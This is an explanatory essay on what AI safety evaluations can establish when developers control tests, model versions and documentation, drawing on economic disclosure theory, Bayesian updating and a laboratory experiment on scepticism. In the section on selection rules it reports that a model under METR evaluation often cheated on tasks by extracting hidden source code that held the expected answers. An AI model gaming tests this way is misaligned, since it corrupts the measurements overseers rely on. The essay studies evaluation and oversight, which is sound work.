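# What AI evaluations can establish when the developer chooses the evidence

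## What does it mean for a developer to choose the evidence?

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable models evaluate them before release. They also bring in outside organisations to run separate tests or check the company's reasoning. The results affect whether a model goes on sale and what governments and the public believe about its dangers.

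The developer is the company that built the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The evaluator is the outside party that draws a conclusion from the evidence or uses it to decide on release. The public reads the evaluator's report but seldom sees any of the evidence behind it.

Evaluators mostly work with what developers give them. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do without human help, lists its model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it can't test a closed model that is not yet on sale unless the developer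 provides access.

That dependence may be decreasing. In September 2026 the leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if access, resources or influence on decisions fall short. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator that looks for models covertly working against their developers.

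Economists have studied the same problem for decades using other examples, such as a seller who knows the faults of the goods, a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order, and a drug company with several unpublished trials. They call the party with the evidence the sender, and they call the party who must make the decision the receiver. Under some conditions, a sender who is free to stay silent ends up revealing everything, which is called unraveling. Under others, a sender who must reveal every result still gains by designing the test, which is the subject of the theory of Bayesian persuasion.

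### Three means of control

First, the developer controls test access: which tests the evaluator may run, with what tools and for how long. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". By early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to allow a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Too little time can limit an evaluation as much as narrow scope can. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for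 such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to provide. Versions include checkpoints saved at different points in training, some with safeguards and some without. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which the name suggests lacked the usual guardrails. This was fairly generous access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often got only the final checkpoint shortly before release, too late to catch problems that had arisen during development.

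The third way a developer chooses the evidence is through documentation. Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, but the public version had passages removed, so METR and the public read different evidence for the same conclusion.

Developers can choose the evidence without acting in bad faith. Charnock and colleagues list ordinary reasons for holding back, including the theft of trade secrets, leaks that would help attackers, and the staff time that outside testing takes. Still, readers have to ask whether the developer's choices depended on what the results were likely to show. Removing a paragraph because it describes the model's architecture leaves out some detail, but removing it because it describes a failure also changes how readers should interpret the rest.

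### Bayes' rule and test designs

To say how much a result should change someone's mind, one needs a rule for changing it. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. Take the claim that a model is safe, and write the prior (the probability before seeing the evidence) as odds of safe to unsafe. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result if safe) / P(result if unsafe).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a result is three times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one, it triples the odds that the model is safe, whatever they were before. Even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable from both.

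A test design sets the probability of each result for a safe model and for an unsafe one. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor's investigation in the same way, with one set of probabilities for a guilty defendant and another for an innocent one. If the only results are pass and fail, the design is a pair of pass rates, the first for safe models and the second for unsafe ones. A perfect test has the pair (1, 0), so safe models always pass and unsafe ones never do. A test with the pair (1, 1) is worthless because everything passes. The pair (0.9, 0.9) is just as worthless, though its failures may make it look stricter.

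"Safe" here stands for whatever claim is being evaluated. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one such claim was that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. The two-state version is a simplification, because real claims are rarely this clear-cut and real pass rates are hard to know, especially for unsafe models, since nobody has a labelled collection of them. It still shows the effects of selection.

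### The release example

Suppose a model is safe with probability 1/2. An evaluator must approve its release or refuse it, and the payoffs are these:

| | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a safe model | +1 | 1 |
| Approve an unsafe model | −3 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) uses the same numbers for a buyer deciding whether to adopt a product of unknown quality. If the evaluator believes the model is safe with probability *p*, approval is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average. This is positive when *p* is above 3/4, so the evaluator approves. At exactly 3/4 the evaluator is indifferent, and by convention approves. The threshold depends on the choice of −3 as the value of approving an unsafe model. If that value were −99, the threshold would be 99 percent.

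With no test, the evaluator's probability that a model is safe stays at 1/2. Approving would be worth −1 on average, so it refuses and gets 0. With a perfect test, it approves the safe half of models and refuses the rest, for an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. If the evaluator reads evidence correctly, no test design can give it an average above 1/2 or below 0, since it can always ignore the result and refuse. An evaluator who misreads the evidence can do worse than 0.

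The conflict arises because the developer gets 1 from approval whether or not the model is safe, as its column shows. Real companies are not quite this indifferent, since a disaster with their own model would hurt them too, but the assumption isolates the incentive that an outside check is meant to counter.

### Talk, hard evidence and promises

Suppose the developer knows whether its model is safe and simply tells the evaluator. If the evaluator believed it, the developer of an unsafe model would also say "safe" and receive the payoff of 1. Both kinds of developer would then say "safe" equally often, so the statement would have a likelihood ratio of one and the evaluator's probability that the model is safe would remain 1/2. Economists call a set of strategies and beliefs an equilibrium if no party gains by changing its own strategy and the beliefs follow from the strategies. It is not an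 equilibrium for only safe developers to say "safe" and for the evaluator to trust them, because an unsafe developer would gain by saying "safe" too.

A developer can withhold hard evidence but cannot forge it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's survey of earlier work describes two lines of models. In one, the sender can send any message without penalty. In the other, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, the sender must tell the truth but can leave some of it out. Test runs that the evaluator carries out itself and complete logs that it can check are close to hard evidence. A company's assurance is closer to the messages in the first line of models. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Unlike the messages in those models, a false attestation would carry legal and reputational risks, but METR could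 not check it as it could check a log.

Experience with medicines suggests that, as a first approximation, it is fair to assume developers hide evidence but do not forge it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, observe that falsification of trial data is rarer than concealment or delay, and usually brings harsher penalties. Late reporting is common. In a count they cite of 4,209 trials legally required to submit results, about 41 percent did so within the year allowed.

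A developer can also make promises about its evidence. Economists call a promise about testing, reporting or deciding a commitment if its maker cannot later break it. Arieli and Stewart break the commitment of the sender, here the developer, into three parts: the receiver knows exactly which test the sender ran, the sender discloses everything it found, and the sender cannot fabricate or misreport a result. Hard evidence supplies only the third, so a developer can hand over a genuine test result without disclosing how many other results there were.

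### One pass, two meanings

Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe model passes it with probability 1/3. The developer commits to showing the result whatever it is, runs the test once, and the model passes. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3. If the evaluator started with even odds that the model was safe, the odds are now three to one, a probability of 3/4, and the evaluator approves.

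Now suppose the developer runs the same test five times in private and shows the evaluator one pass if it has one. Assume that the runs are independent, given whether the model is safe. An unsafe model fails all five with probability (2/3)⁵ = 32/243, so it produces at least one pass with probability 211/243, or about 0.87. A safe model still produces one every time. The likelihood ratio falls to 243/211, about 1.15, and the posterior probability that the model is safe falls to 243/454, about 0.54, so the evaluator should refuse.

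The evaluator sees the same document in both cases, a genuine log of one genuine pass. Dai and colleagues define the receiver's "naive belief" as the belief it would hold if it took the disclosed results to be all the results. Here that belief is 3/4. An evaluator that acts on it approves every safe model and 87 percent of the unsafe ones. Its average payoff is 1/2 − 3 × 1/2 × 0.87, or about −0.80, which is worse than if it had refused every model without reading the logs.

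The harm comes from choosing which result to show after seeing them all, not from the extra runs themselves. If the developer showed all five results and all were passes, the odds of safety would be 3⁵ = 243 to one, a probability above 0.99. If it picked one of the five at random before looking at any, and showed that one, a pass would again put the probability of safety at 3/4, as with a single run.

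Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines coarsening at random, a condition that separates these cases. The naive reading is correct when the report was equally probable in every state of the world compatible with it. Drawing a run by lot meets this condition because run three comes up one time in five, whatever the results were. Picking a pass at random does not, because the developer shows run three one time in five if all five runs passed, but always shows it if it was the only pass. The choice of run three is therefore a slight hint that other runs failed, which in this example happens only with an unsafe model.

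The Monty Hall puzzle, one of the examples Grünwald and Halpern start from, illustrates the same point. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the host always opens another door with a goat behind it, choosing at random when there are two, the odds are two to one in favour of switching to door 2, not even as the naive reading suggests. The host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but would have opened it only half the time if the car was behind door 1. The contestant cannot work out these odds without knowing the host's rule.

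We can therefore say that a result *establishes* a claim to the extent that it should move a reader who knows how the result was selected. This depends as much on the selection rule as on the result. In the release example, a single run that the developer committed to in advance should raise the reader's probability of safety to 3/4, while the best of five runs should barely change it.

Selection rules can change a result even when the evaluator sets them and nobody hides anything. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, and counting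 them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures with the rule behind each, and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

Often the evaluator does not know which selection rule the developer used and has to assign probabilities to several. Suppose the evaluator thinks the developer is equally likely to have committed to a single run or to have reported the best of five, whether or not the model is safe. The developer of an unsafe model then has a pass to show with probability of about 0.60, the average of 1/3 and 0.87, and the evaluator's posterior that the model is safe after seeing a pass is about 0.62. The evaluator refuses, even if the developer ran the test only once. A developer with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to want its selection rule known and checkable.

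The public has the same difficulty, but it must allow for both what the developer showed the evaluator and what the evaluator was able to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains part of how the second selection worked. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also have left the exercise silently before approving any such information for publication. Readers who know these terms can allow for them, but those who see only the headline finding are like an evaluator who is shown one passing run without being told how many runs there were.

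## Why would a rational evaluator read silence as bad news?

Suppose the evaluator holding one passing log now learns that the developer ran the test five times. A safe model passes every run, so its developer would have four more passes to hand over. If the developer withholds the other four logs, the evaluator should conclude that at least one records a failure and refuse, just as if it had seen the failure.

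Two economists turned this reasoning into a theorem. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may put any true label on the box, or none. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may report or conceal each piece of data about a product but can't misreport any.

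An evaluator who reasoned this way would assume the worst that a vague assurance allows. If a developer said only that its model falls below a danger threshold, the evaluator would assume that the model falls just below it.

### Five safety scores

Suppose a developer has a certified safety score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 for its model, and the evaluator considers each score equally likely. The developer can show the certificate or stay silent. It wants the evaluator's estimate of the score to be as high as possible, perhaps because the evaluator would then allow a wider release.

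If every developer stayed silent, the evaluator would estimate each one's score at the average, 60. Developers with 80 or 100 would then gain by showing their certificates. Once they do, a silent developer's score can only be 20, 40 or 60, and the evaluator's estimate of it falls to 40.

| Scores of the developers still silent | Evaluator's estimate after silence | Developers who gain by disclosing |
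|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

Only the developer with the worst score has no reason to disclose it, so an evaluator can infer that score from the developer's silence. The rows are steps in this reasoning, so nobody has to watch developers drop out one by one. Grossman stresses that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller. This matters for AI because an evaluator may see only a few models a year from each company.

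The result doesn't depend on bad scores being common. Suppose only one developer in a hundred has a score of 20 and the other four scores are equally likely. The evaluator's estimate for a silent developer then starts at 69.5 and falls to about 49.4 and then 39.2. A developer with a score of 40 still gains by disclosing, though by less than one point, so the evaluator ends up treating silence as a 20.

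In the release example, the argument takes one step. If the developer has hard evidence of whether its model is safe, a developer with a safe model shows that evidence and wins approval, so the evaluator refuses any developer that stays silent. The evaluator's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with a perfect test, even though disclosure is voluntary.

### The proof

In equilibrium, at most one score stays hidden. If developers with two or more different scores stayed silent, the evaluator's estimate after silence would be an average of those scores, and so lower than the highest of them. The developer with the highest score would then do better to show its certificate. Any hidden score must also be the lowest, because otherwise a developer with a lower score would go silent too and pass for a better one.

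Developers can also be vague without being silent, for instance by proving only that the score is at least 40. Milgrom's proof covers every such report. Write *θ* for the true score and *m* for the evaluator's estimate after the report. The developer could always have proved *θ* exactly, so in equilibrium it makes a vaguer report only if *m* ≥ *θ*. This holds for every score. But the evaluator's beliefs follow from the developer's strategy, so its estimates are correct on average:

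E[*m*] = E[*θ*].

If *m* is never below *θ* and the two have the same average, they must be equal for every score that can occur. The evaluator therefore always learns the true score. A 20 could look better than it is only if some higher score looked worse, and a developer with that higher score won't accept this.

Suppose the evaluator assumes the lowest score consistent with each report, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Full disclosure is then an equilibrium, because no developer can gain by being vague.

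Milgrom has to rule out one odd case, in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman may as well say nothing useful, and the buyer then loses nothing by ignoring him. He does this by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, including an unexpected one. A regulator that had decided in advance would violate this requirement, and developers would have no reason to show it anything.

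### What the proof assumes

An evaluator can read silence as bad news only if it knows that the developer has the evidence. This is plausible for standard capability tests, because an AI company could hardly develop a model without running them. It is less plausible for an unusual test, such as one for a rare kind of sabotage, which the company may never have run. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two standard reasons for incomplete unraveling, which are doubt about whether the sender is informed and the cost of disclosure.

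Disclosure is not free for AI developers, but full disclosure can survive small costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that it can remain an equilibrium if no sender's cost exceeds what it gains by revealing its information instead of being taken for the worst type. In the five-score example, a developer with a score of 40 gains 20 points by disclosing instead of being taken for a 20, so disclosure could cost it almost 20 points without breaking the equilibrium. The evaluator would have to keep assuming the worst about silence, and equilibria with less disclosure may also exist.

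Developers must also be unable to forge the evidence. Grossman gives the counterexample of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot check. A developer's bare assurance that its model is safe has the same problem.

Grossman proposes warranties as a substitute when nobody can check a claim directly. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can see whether it breaks down. With a full warranty the buyer needn't care about quality, so a seller who offers less invites suspicion. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a developer's promise to pay for any harm its model causes. Such a promise is worth no more than the company can pay, which may be far less than the damage from a catastrophe.

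Genuine evidence is still not enough if the evaluator can't tell whether it is complete. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Mathis (2008) points out in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* that an expert who hands over every document he has may still be unable to prove that there are no more. To prove its evidence complete, an AI developer would need something like an uneditable record of every test run. The assumption that completeness can be checked may be the most demanding one, because a company can run a test on its own computers and leave no trace outside.

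To read silence as bad news, an evaluator has to know which way the developer wants to move the evaluator's beliefs. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that Grossman and Milgrom both assume every type of sender strictly prefers beliefs to move in one direction. An AI company normally wants its model to look safe. Its preference about how capable the model looks is less clear, since it may want customers to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it falls short of a danger threshold.

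The argument assumes a sceptical evaluator, who treats a missing result as a bad one and is free to act on that. If the evaluator reads "no result reported" as "no problem found", developers with poor scores have a reason to stay silent. They also have a reason if the evaluator privately infers a bad result but has no power to refuse release or publish doubts.

Finally, the developer must benefit from every small improvement in the evaluator's estimate. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, point out that this condition fails when the evaluator has only a few possible actions, such as approving or refusing. Full disclosure is then still an equilibrium, but there can be others in which the developer withholds information. This problem doesn't arise in the release example because there are only two states, and proof of safety changes the evaluator's decision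 from refusal to approval.

### Beyond the simple seller

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, later extended the result to senders whose ideal action depends on what they know, giving conditions under which full disclosure is still the only equilibrium outcome. Mathis illustrates this with a doctor who diagnoses a patient before the patient authorises surgery. Both want more surgery for a worse condition, but the doctor wants less than the patient in mild cases and more in severe ones. The patient should then interpret a vague diagnosis as a middling case. The doctor wants mild cases to look milder and severe cases to look more severe, so the doctor gains nothing by being vague.

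Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, give a general way to find the right suspicion. Draw an arrow from each type of sender to every type it would like to pass for. Within any group, a worst-case type is one that no other member wants to pass for. Full disclosure is an equilibrium, with the reader blaming any unexpected message on a single type, exactly when two conditions hold:

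- Whenever a message proves that the sender belongs to some group, that group has a worst-case type.
- Each type has its own message proving that it belongs to a group in which it is the worst case.

With the five safety scores, every arrow points from a lower score to a higher one, so the worst-case type in any group is the one with the lowest score. To meet the second condition, a developer with a score of 60 only has to prove that its score is at least 60, not the exact figure.

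The method fails when developers' incentives to pass for one another form a loop. Suppose one developer has a powerful model that it wants regulators to think is weak, and another has a weak model that it wants investors to think is powerful. Each would like to pass for the other. If the evaluator can't tell which aim a silent developer has, no guess is safe, because whichever type the evaluator assumes, the other type gains by staying silent.

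Hagenbach and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which an expert with a hidden bias advises on a choice between two policies. Full disclosure is still possible there if the decision-maker can keep the status quo, prefers it to choosing at random, and knows that the expert would rather have either policy than the status quo. An evaluator's refusal could have the same effect on both developers if they fear it enough.

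*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) extends the theory to several parties who can each certify private information before they compete. In one example, firms make the same product and each knows only its own costs. A firm earns less if its competitors think its costs are high, so the firm with the lowest costs proves what its costs are. The others then follow for the same reason as the developers with scores of 80, 60 and 40.

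The reader's time may also be limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data, which are independent given the product's quality. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that each of the rest is no better than the worst one reported. An evaluator who has time for only three of ten test scores, and is shown 90, 85 and 70, would assume the other seven are 70 or lower, so the selection wouldn't mislead the evaluator even though the exact scores would remain unknown.

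### Rival informants

Courts hear two sides, each with a reason to bring out what the other would rather hide, instead of relying only on a sceptical judge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this helps. A strategically sophisticated reader who knows the relevant variables and the informants' interests may need only one informant, because the unraveling argument works without competition. Competition is not generally enough for a reader who lacks this knowledge or sophistication, but the reader needs less of both if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

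In the five-run example, a naive evaluator does much better when an opponent can also show evidence. When the evaluator saw only the pass the developer chose, its payoff averaged about −0.80. Now suppose that someone who wants the release refused has the same five logs. This opponent can't forge a failure but will show any that exists, so an unsafe model is approved only if it passes all five runs, which happens with probability 1/243. The evaluator is still just as naive, but its average payoff rises to about 0.49, nearly that of a perfect test.

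Mathis describes a related result by Lipman and Seppi, in which informants can prove only part of what they know. The decision-maker can believe any claim until another informant refutes it. This works only with at least two informants whose preferences conflict.

An unreleased AI model has no obvious opponent. Competitors would have a motive to expose its failures, but they can't see the logs. Employees can, but most of them share the company's interest in release. Outside researchers can look for failures once the model is on sale, which is too late to affect the decision to release it.

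In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that adding informants can leave the reader worse off when disclosure is costly. Each informant may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose more.

### Would voluntary disclosure be enough?

Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, governments have no need to require it, because sellers will disclose anyway. He argued that a broad legal duty to disclose could do harm, since sellers who feared lawsuits would bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. He would keep the law against lying, on which his theorem depends. He also warned readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution" once disclosure or warranties are costly.

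Applied to AI, the argument would be that governments don't need to make developers publish their safety results. Evaluators would assume that any missing result was the worst possible one, so every developer with a better result would publish it. This requires all the proof's assumptions to hold at once for each result that matters. Evidence that can't be forged is little use if the evaluator doesn't know it exists, and the evaluator's scepticism has no effect if the developer can release the model anyway.

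The evaluator also has to know what to ask. Grossman accepts that his theorem fits best when only a few specific facts matter to the buyer, who can ask about each one. A house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know where to begin, and Grossman thinks the case for a disclosure law is stronger there. AI models are more like houses in this respect. An evaluator can notice that a cyberattack score is missing, but can't notice that a test is missing for a failure only the developer has seen.

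Even then, the policy argument applies only to evidence that already exists. Milgrom (2008) asks in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* whether sellers will do too little or too much testing when testing and reporting are costly. The unraveling theorem doesn't resolve this question because it assumes the seller already knows the quality of the goods. A developer who has never tested its model for sabotage has no sabotage result to withhold. If the evaluator can't distinguish that developer from one who ran the test and disliked the result, it can no longer infer from silence that a developer has something to hide.

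## When does withholding evidence succeed?

A developer gains by withholding a test result if the result is bad enough and the evaluator can't tell whether the developer ran the test. A simple model shows how bad the result has to be.

### Doubt about whether the evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager who stays silent may have no forecast or a bad one. Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed this explanation mathematically in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

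Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer has hard evidence of the quality with probability *p*, regardless of what the quality is. Otherwise, it has nothing to show and cannot prove that it has nothing. As with the five safety scores, the developer wants the evaluator's estimate of quality to be as high as possible.

Write *t* for the evaluator's estimate after silence. A developer with evidence shows it if the quality is above *t* and hides it if the quality is below. Two kinds of developer are therefore silent. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A share *pt* are hiding a quality below *t*, and their average is *t*/2. In equilibrium the evaluator's estimate equals the average of the whole silent group:

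*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that the developer has evidence | Developers hide quality below | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
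| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As *p* approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and unraveling returns, but slowly. If the evaluator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a developer has no evidence, the worst 9 percent of developers with evidence can still hide it. For that share to fall to 1 percent, the evaluator would have to put the chance at about 1 in 10,000.

More testing can also, at first, increase the share of all developers who are hiding something. When *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the threshold falls, but this share rises from 21 to 25 percent because more developers have something to hide.

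Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Stanford lecture notes on these models, points out that the threshold is always below the average quality. Developers without evidence are average as a group, and those hiding evidence lower the estimate for everyone who shows none. A developer with average evidence therefore always shows it. Developers with good models and no evidence lose out. At *p* = 0.75, for example, an untested model with a quality of 0.9 gets an estimate of 1/3.

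In the model, good and bad developers are equally likely to have evidence. But if careful companies test more and also build safer AI systems, having no evidence is a bad sign. The evaluator then rates silent developers lower, so fewer developers gain by hiding evidence.

In the release example, doubt about whether the developer has evidence doesn't help a developer with an unsafe model. Suppose there is a 3/4 probability that a developer has proof of whether its model is safe. Developers who can prove safety do so. The silent developers are those with untested models, half of which are safe, and those with proof that their model is unsafe. Only one silent developer in five has a safe model, so the evaluator refuses them all. The evaluator's average payoff falls from 1/2 to 3/8 because it turns away the untested safe models.

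Silence can never raise a rational evaluator's probability of safety, so it leads to approval only if the evaluator would have approved with no evidence at all. Suppose the prior is 9/10 instead of 1/2, and the developer has proof with probability 1/2. After silence, the probability of safety is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. This exceeds the threshold of 3/4, so the evaluator approves every unsafe model. Withholding is therefore most useful to a developer whom the evaluator already trusts. Even then, it fails in this example if the probability of having proof is above 2/3.

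### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia proposed a different reason for silence. In his model everyone knows that the manager has the information, but releasing it costs the firm something. Zhu (2015) calls this a proprietary cost, such as the harm done when competitors use what the firm has revealed, in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of slides on the model. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or good news that wasn't good enough to justify the cost.

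Keep quality uniform between 0 and 1, and let disclosure cost *c*. If every developer with quality below *t* is silent, the evaluator's estimate after silence is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when

*t* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.1, developers in the bottom fifth are silent. With a cost of 1/2 or more, nobody discloses.

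The threshold is twice the cost because some developers' silence makes silence more attractive to others. Developers with quality below *c* would stay silent even if the evaluator assumed their quality was zero. Their silence raises the evaluator's estimate to *c*/2, which makes silence attractive to developers with quality up to 1.5*c*, and so on up to 2*c*. In the five-score example, full disclosure could survive a cost of almost 20 points, but only because no developer scored between 20 and 40. On a continuous scale, some developers are barely better than the worst, so any cost, however small, keeps some of them silent.

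When the evaluator doubts that evidence exists, every developer hiding evidence looks better than it is, but when disclosure is costly, some silent developers look worse than they are. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the evaluator estimates every silent developer's quality at 0.1. A developer with a quality of 0.19 still stays silent, because proving its quality would leave it with only 0.09 after the cost. The evaluator is right about the silent group on average but can't tell its members apart.

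AI developers can argue that disclosing evidence would reveal trade secrets or hazardous details. A full test log may show competitors how a company prompts its model and which tools the model is given, whether the model passed or failed. Developers of safe and unsafe models can therefore give the same reason for withholding the log, and both may be telling the truth.

Developers can also falsely claim that they are withholding evidence to protect a secret. Suppose one developer in four has a secret so valuable that it won't disclose its evidence, and the rest have no secret to protect and could disclose freely. If the evaluator can't tell which developers have a secret, the calculation is the same as for *p* = 0.75 above, with "can't disclose" in place of "has no evidence". Developers without a secret hide any quality below 1/3, and half of all silent developers are making the claim falsely.

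Verrecchia assumed that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news is, an assumption that Smith reports is commonly criticized. It doesn't fit hazardous details well, because a transcript of a model helping to design a pathogen is more dangerous to publish than a transcript of it failing. If a developer withholds only hazardous transcripts, withholding one reveals that the model did something hazardous. If the developer decides before seeing the results to withhold all transcripts of biological tests, a reader learns nothing from the omission.

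Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to act against it. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results. An AI developer worried about both regulators and customers might likewise disclose only middling scores on a test of hacking ability. A reader who assumed that an undisclosed score was the lowest would then be wrong about the most dangerous models.

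Trade secrets lose value over time, so readers can partly check a developer's claim that it withheld evidence for competitive reasons. Zhu notes that a falling proprietary cost would lower the threshold for disclosure and could explain why firms report some figures late. A developer that withheld a training detail to protect its lead should be willing to publish it once the model is obsolete. If it still refuses, competition is a less convincing explanation.

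Developers would also have a reason to commit to secrecy in advance. Disclosure raises estimates for some developers and lowers them for others, but the average estimate stays at 1/2. Before a developer knows its own result, it therefore expects disclosure to bring only a cost, which averages 0.08 when *c* = 0.1. Smith concludes that the firm would prefer to commit never to disclose. The evaluator would prefer disclosure because the information improves its decisions.

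### Readers who are not sceptical enough

So far we have assumed that the evaluator draws the right conclusion when the developer withholds evidence. In a laboratory version of the disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that people often don't (*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*).

In an experiment at Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game over 45 rounds. In each round, a computer paired the participants and showed one of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, with all five equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or leave the message blank, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. Everyone knew these rules, so receivers knew that the sender had seen the number and could report it at no cost.

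If the unraveling argument held, senders would report every number from 2 up, and receivers would guess 1 after a blank. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95 percent of the time and a 3 more than 80 percent of the time, but they reported a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time. Hiding a 2 was the better choice on average, because receivers guessed too high after a blank.

In the sessions where players kept the same role and got no feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 on average after a blank, while the true average was 1.73. Someone who ignored the meaning of silence would have guessed 3, so receivers partly accounted for it, moving about 60 percent of the way from 3 to the correct answer.

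Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses almost exactly. Receivers in the same sessions thought senders reported a 2 about 27 percent of the time, when the true rate was 42 percent. They knew that senders hid low numbers, but underestimated how often senders reported a 2, and so how low the unreported numbers were. Multiplying the payoffs by ten didn't significantly reduce the receivers' losses, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Playing both roles didn't help either.

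Feedback did help receivers guess more accurately. In some sessions the players learned the true number after every round, whether or not the sender had reported it. By the last 15 rounds, receivers in these sessions guessed 1.50 on average after a blank, and the true average was 1.46. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, receivers guessed 2.18 on average after a blank in the same rounds, and the true average was 1.59.

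General statistics were much less useful. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some players how often senders in their session had reported each number, which was enough to calculate the right guess. Among players who had received no feedback until then, the average guess after a blank rose from 2.13 to 2.17 over the next five rounds, an insignificant change in the wrong direction. Their 2021 article accordingly links the lack of scepticism to the absence of repeated feedback.

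Readers of AI safety reports rarely get the kind of feedback that worked. If a report omits a test result, readers may never learn what it was, and so never find out that their guess was too generous. Professional evaluators have more practice than students in a laboratory and may be more suspicious from the start, but practice without feedback didn't correct the guesses of the players in the experiment.

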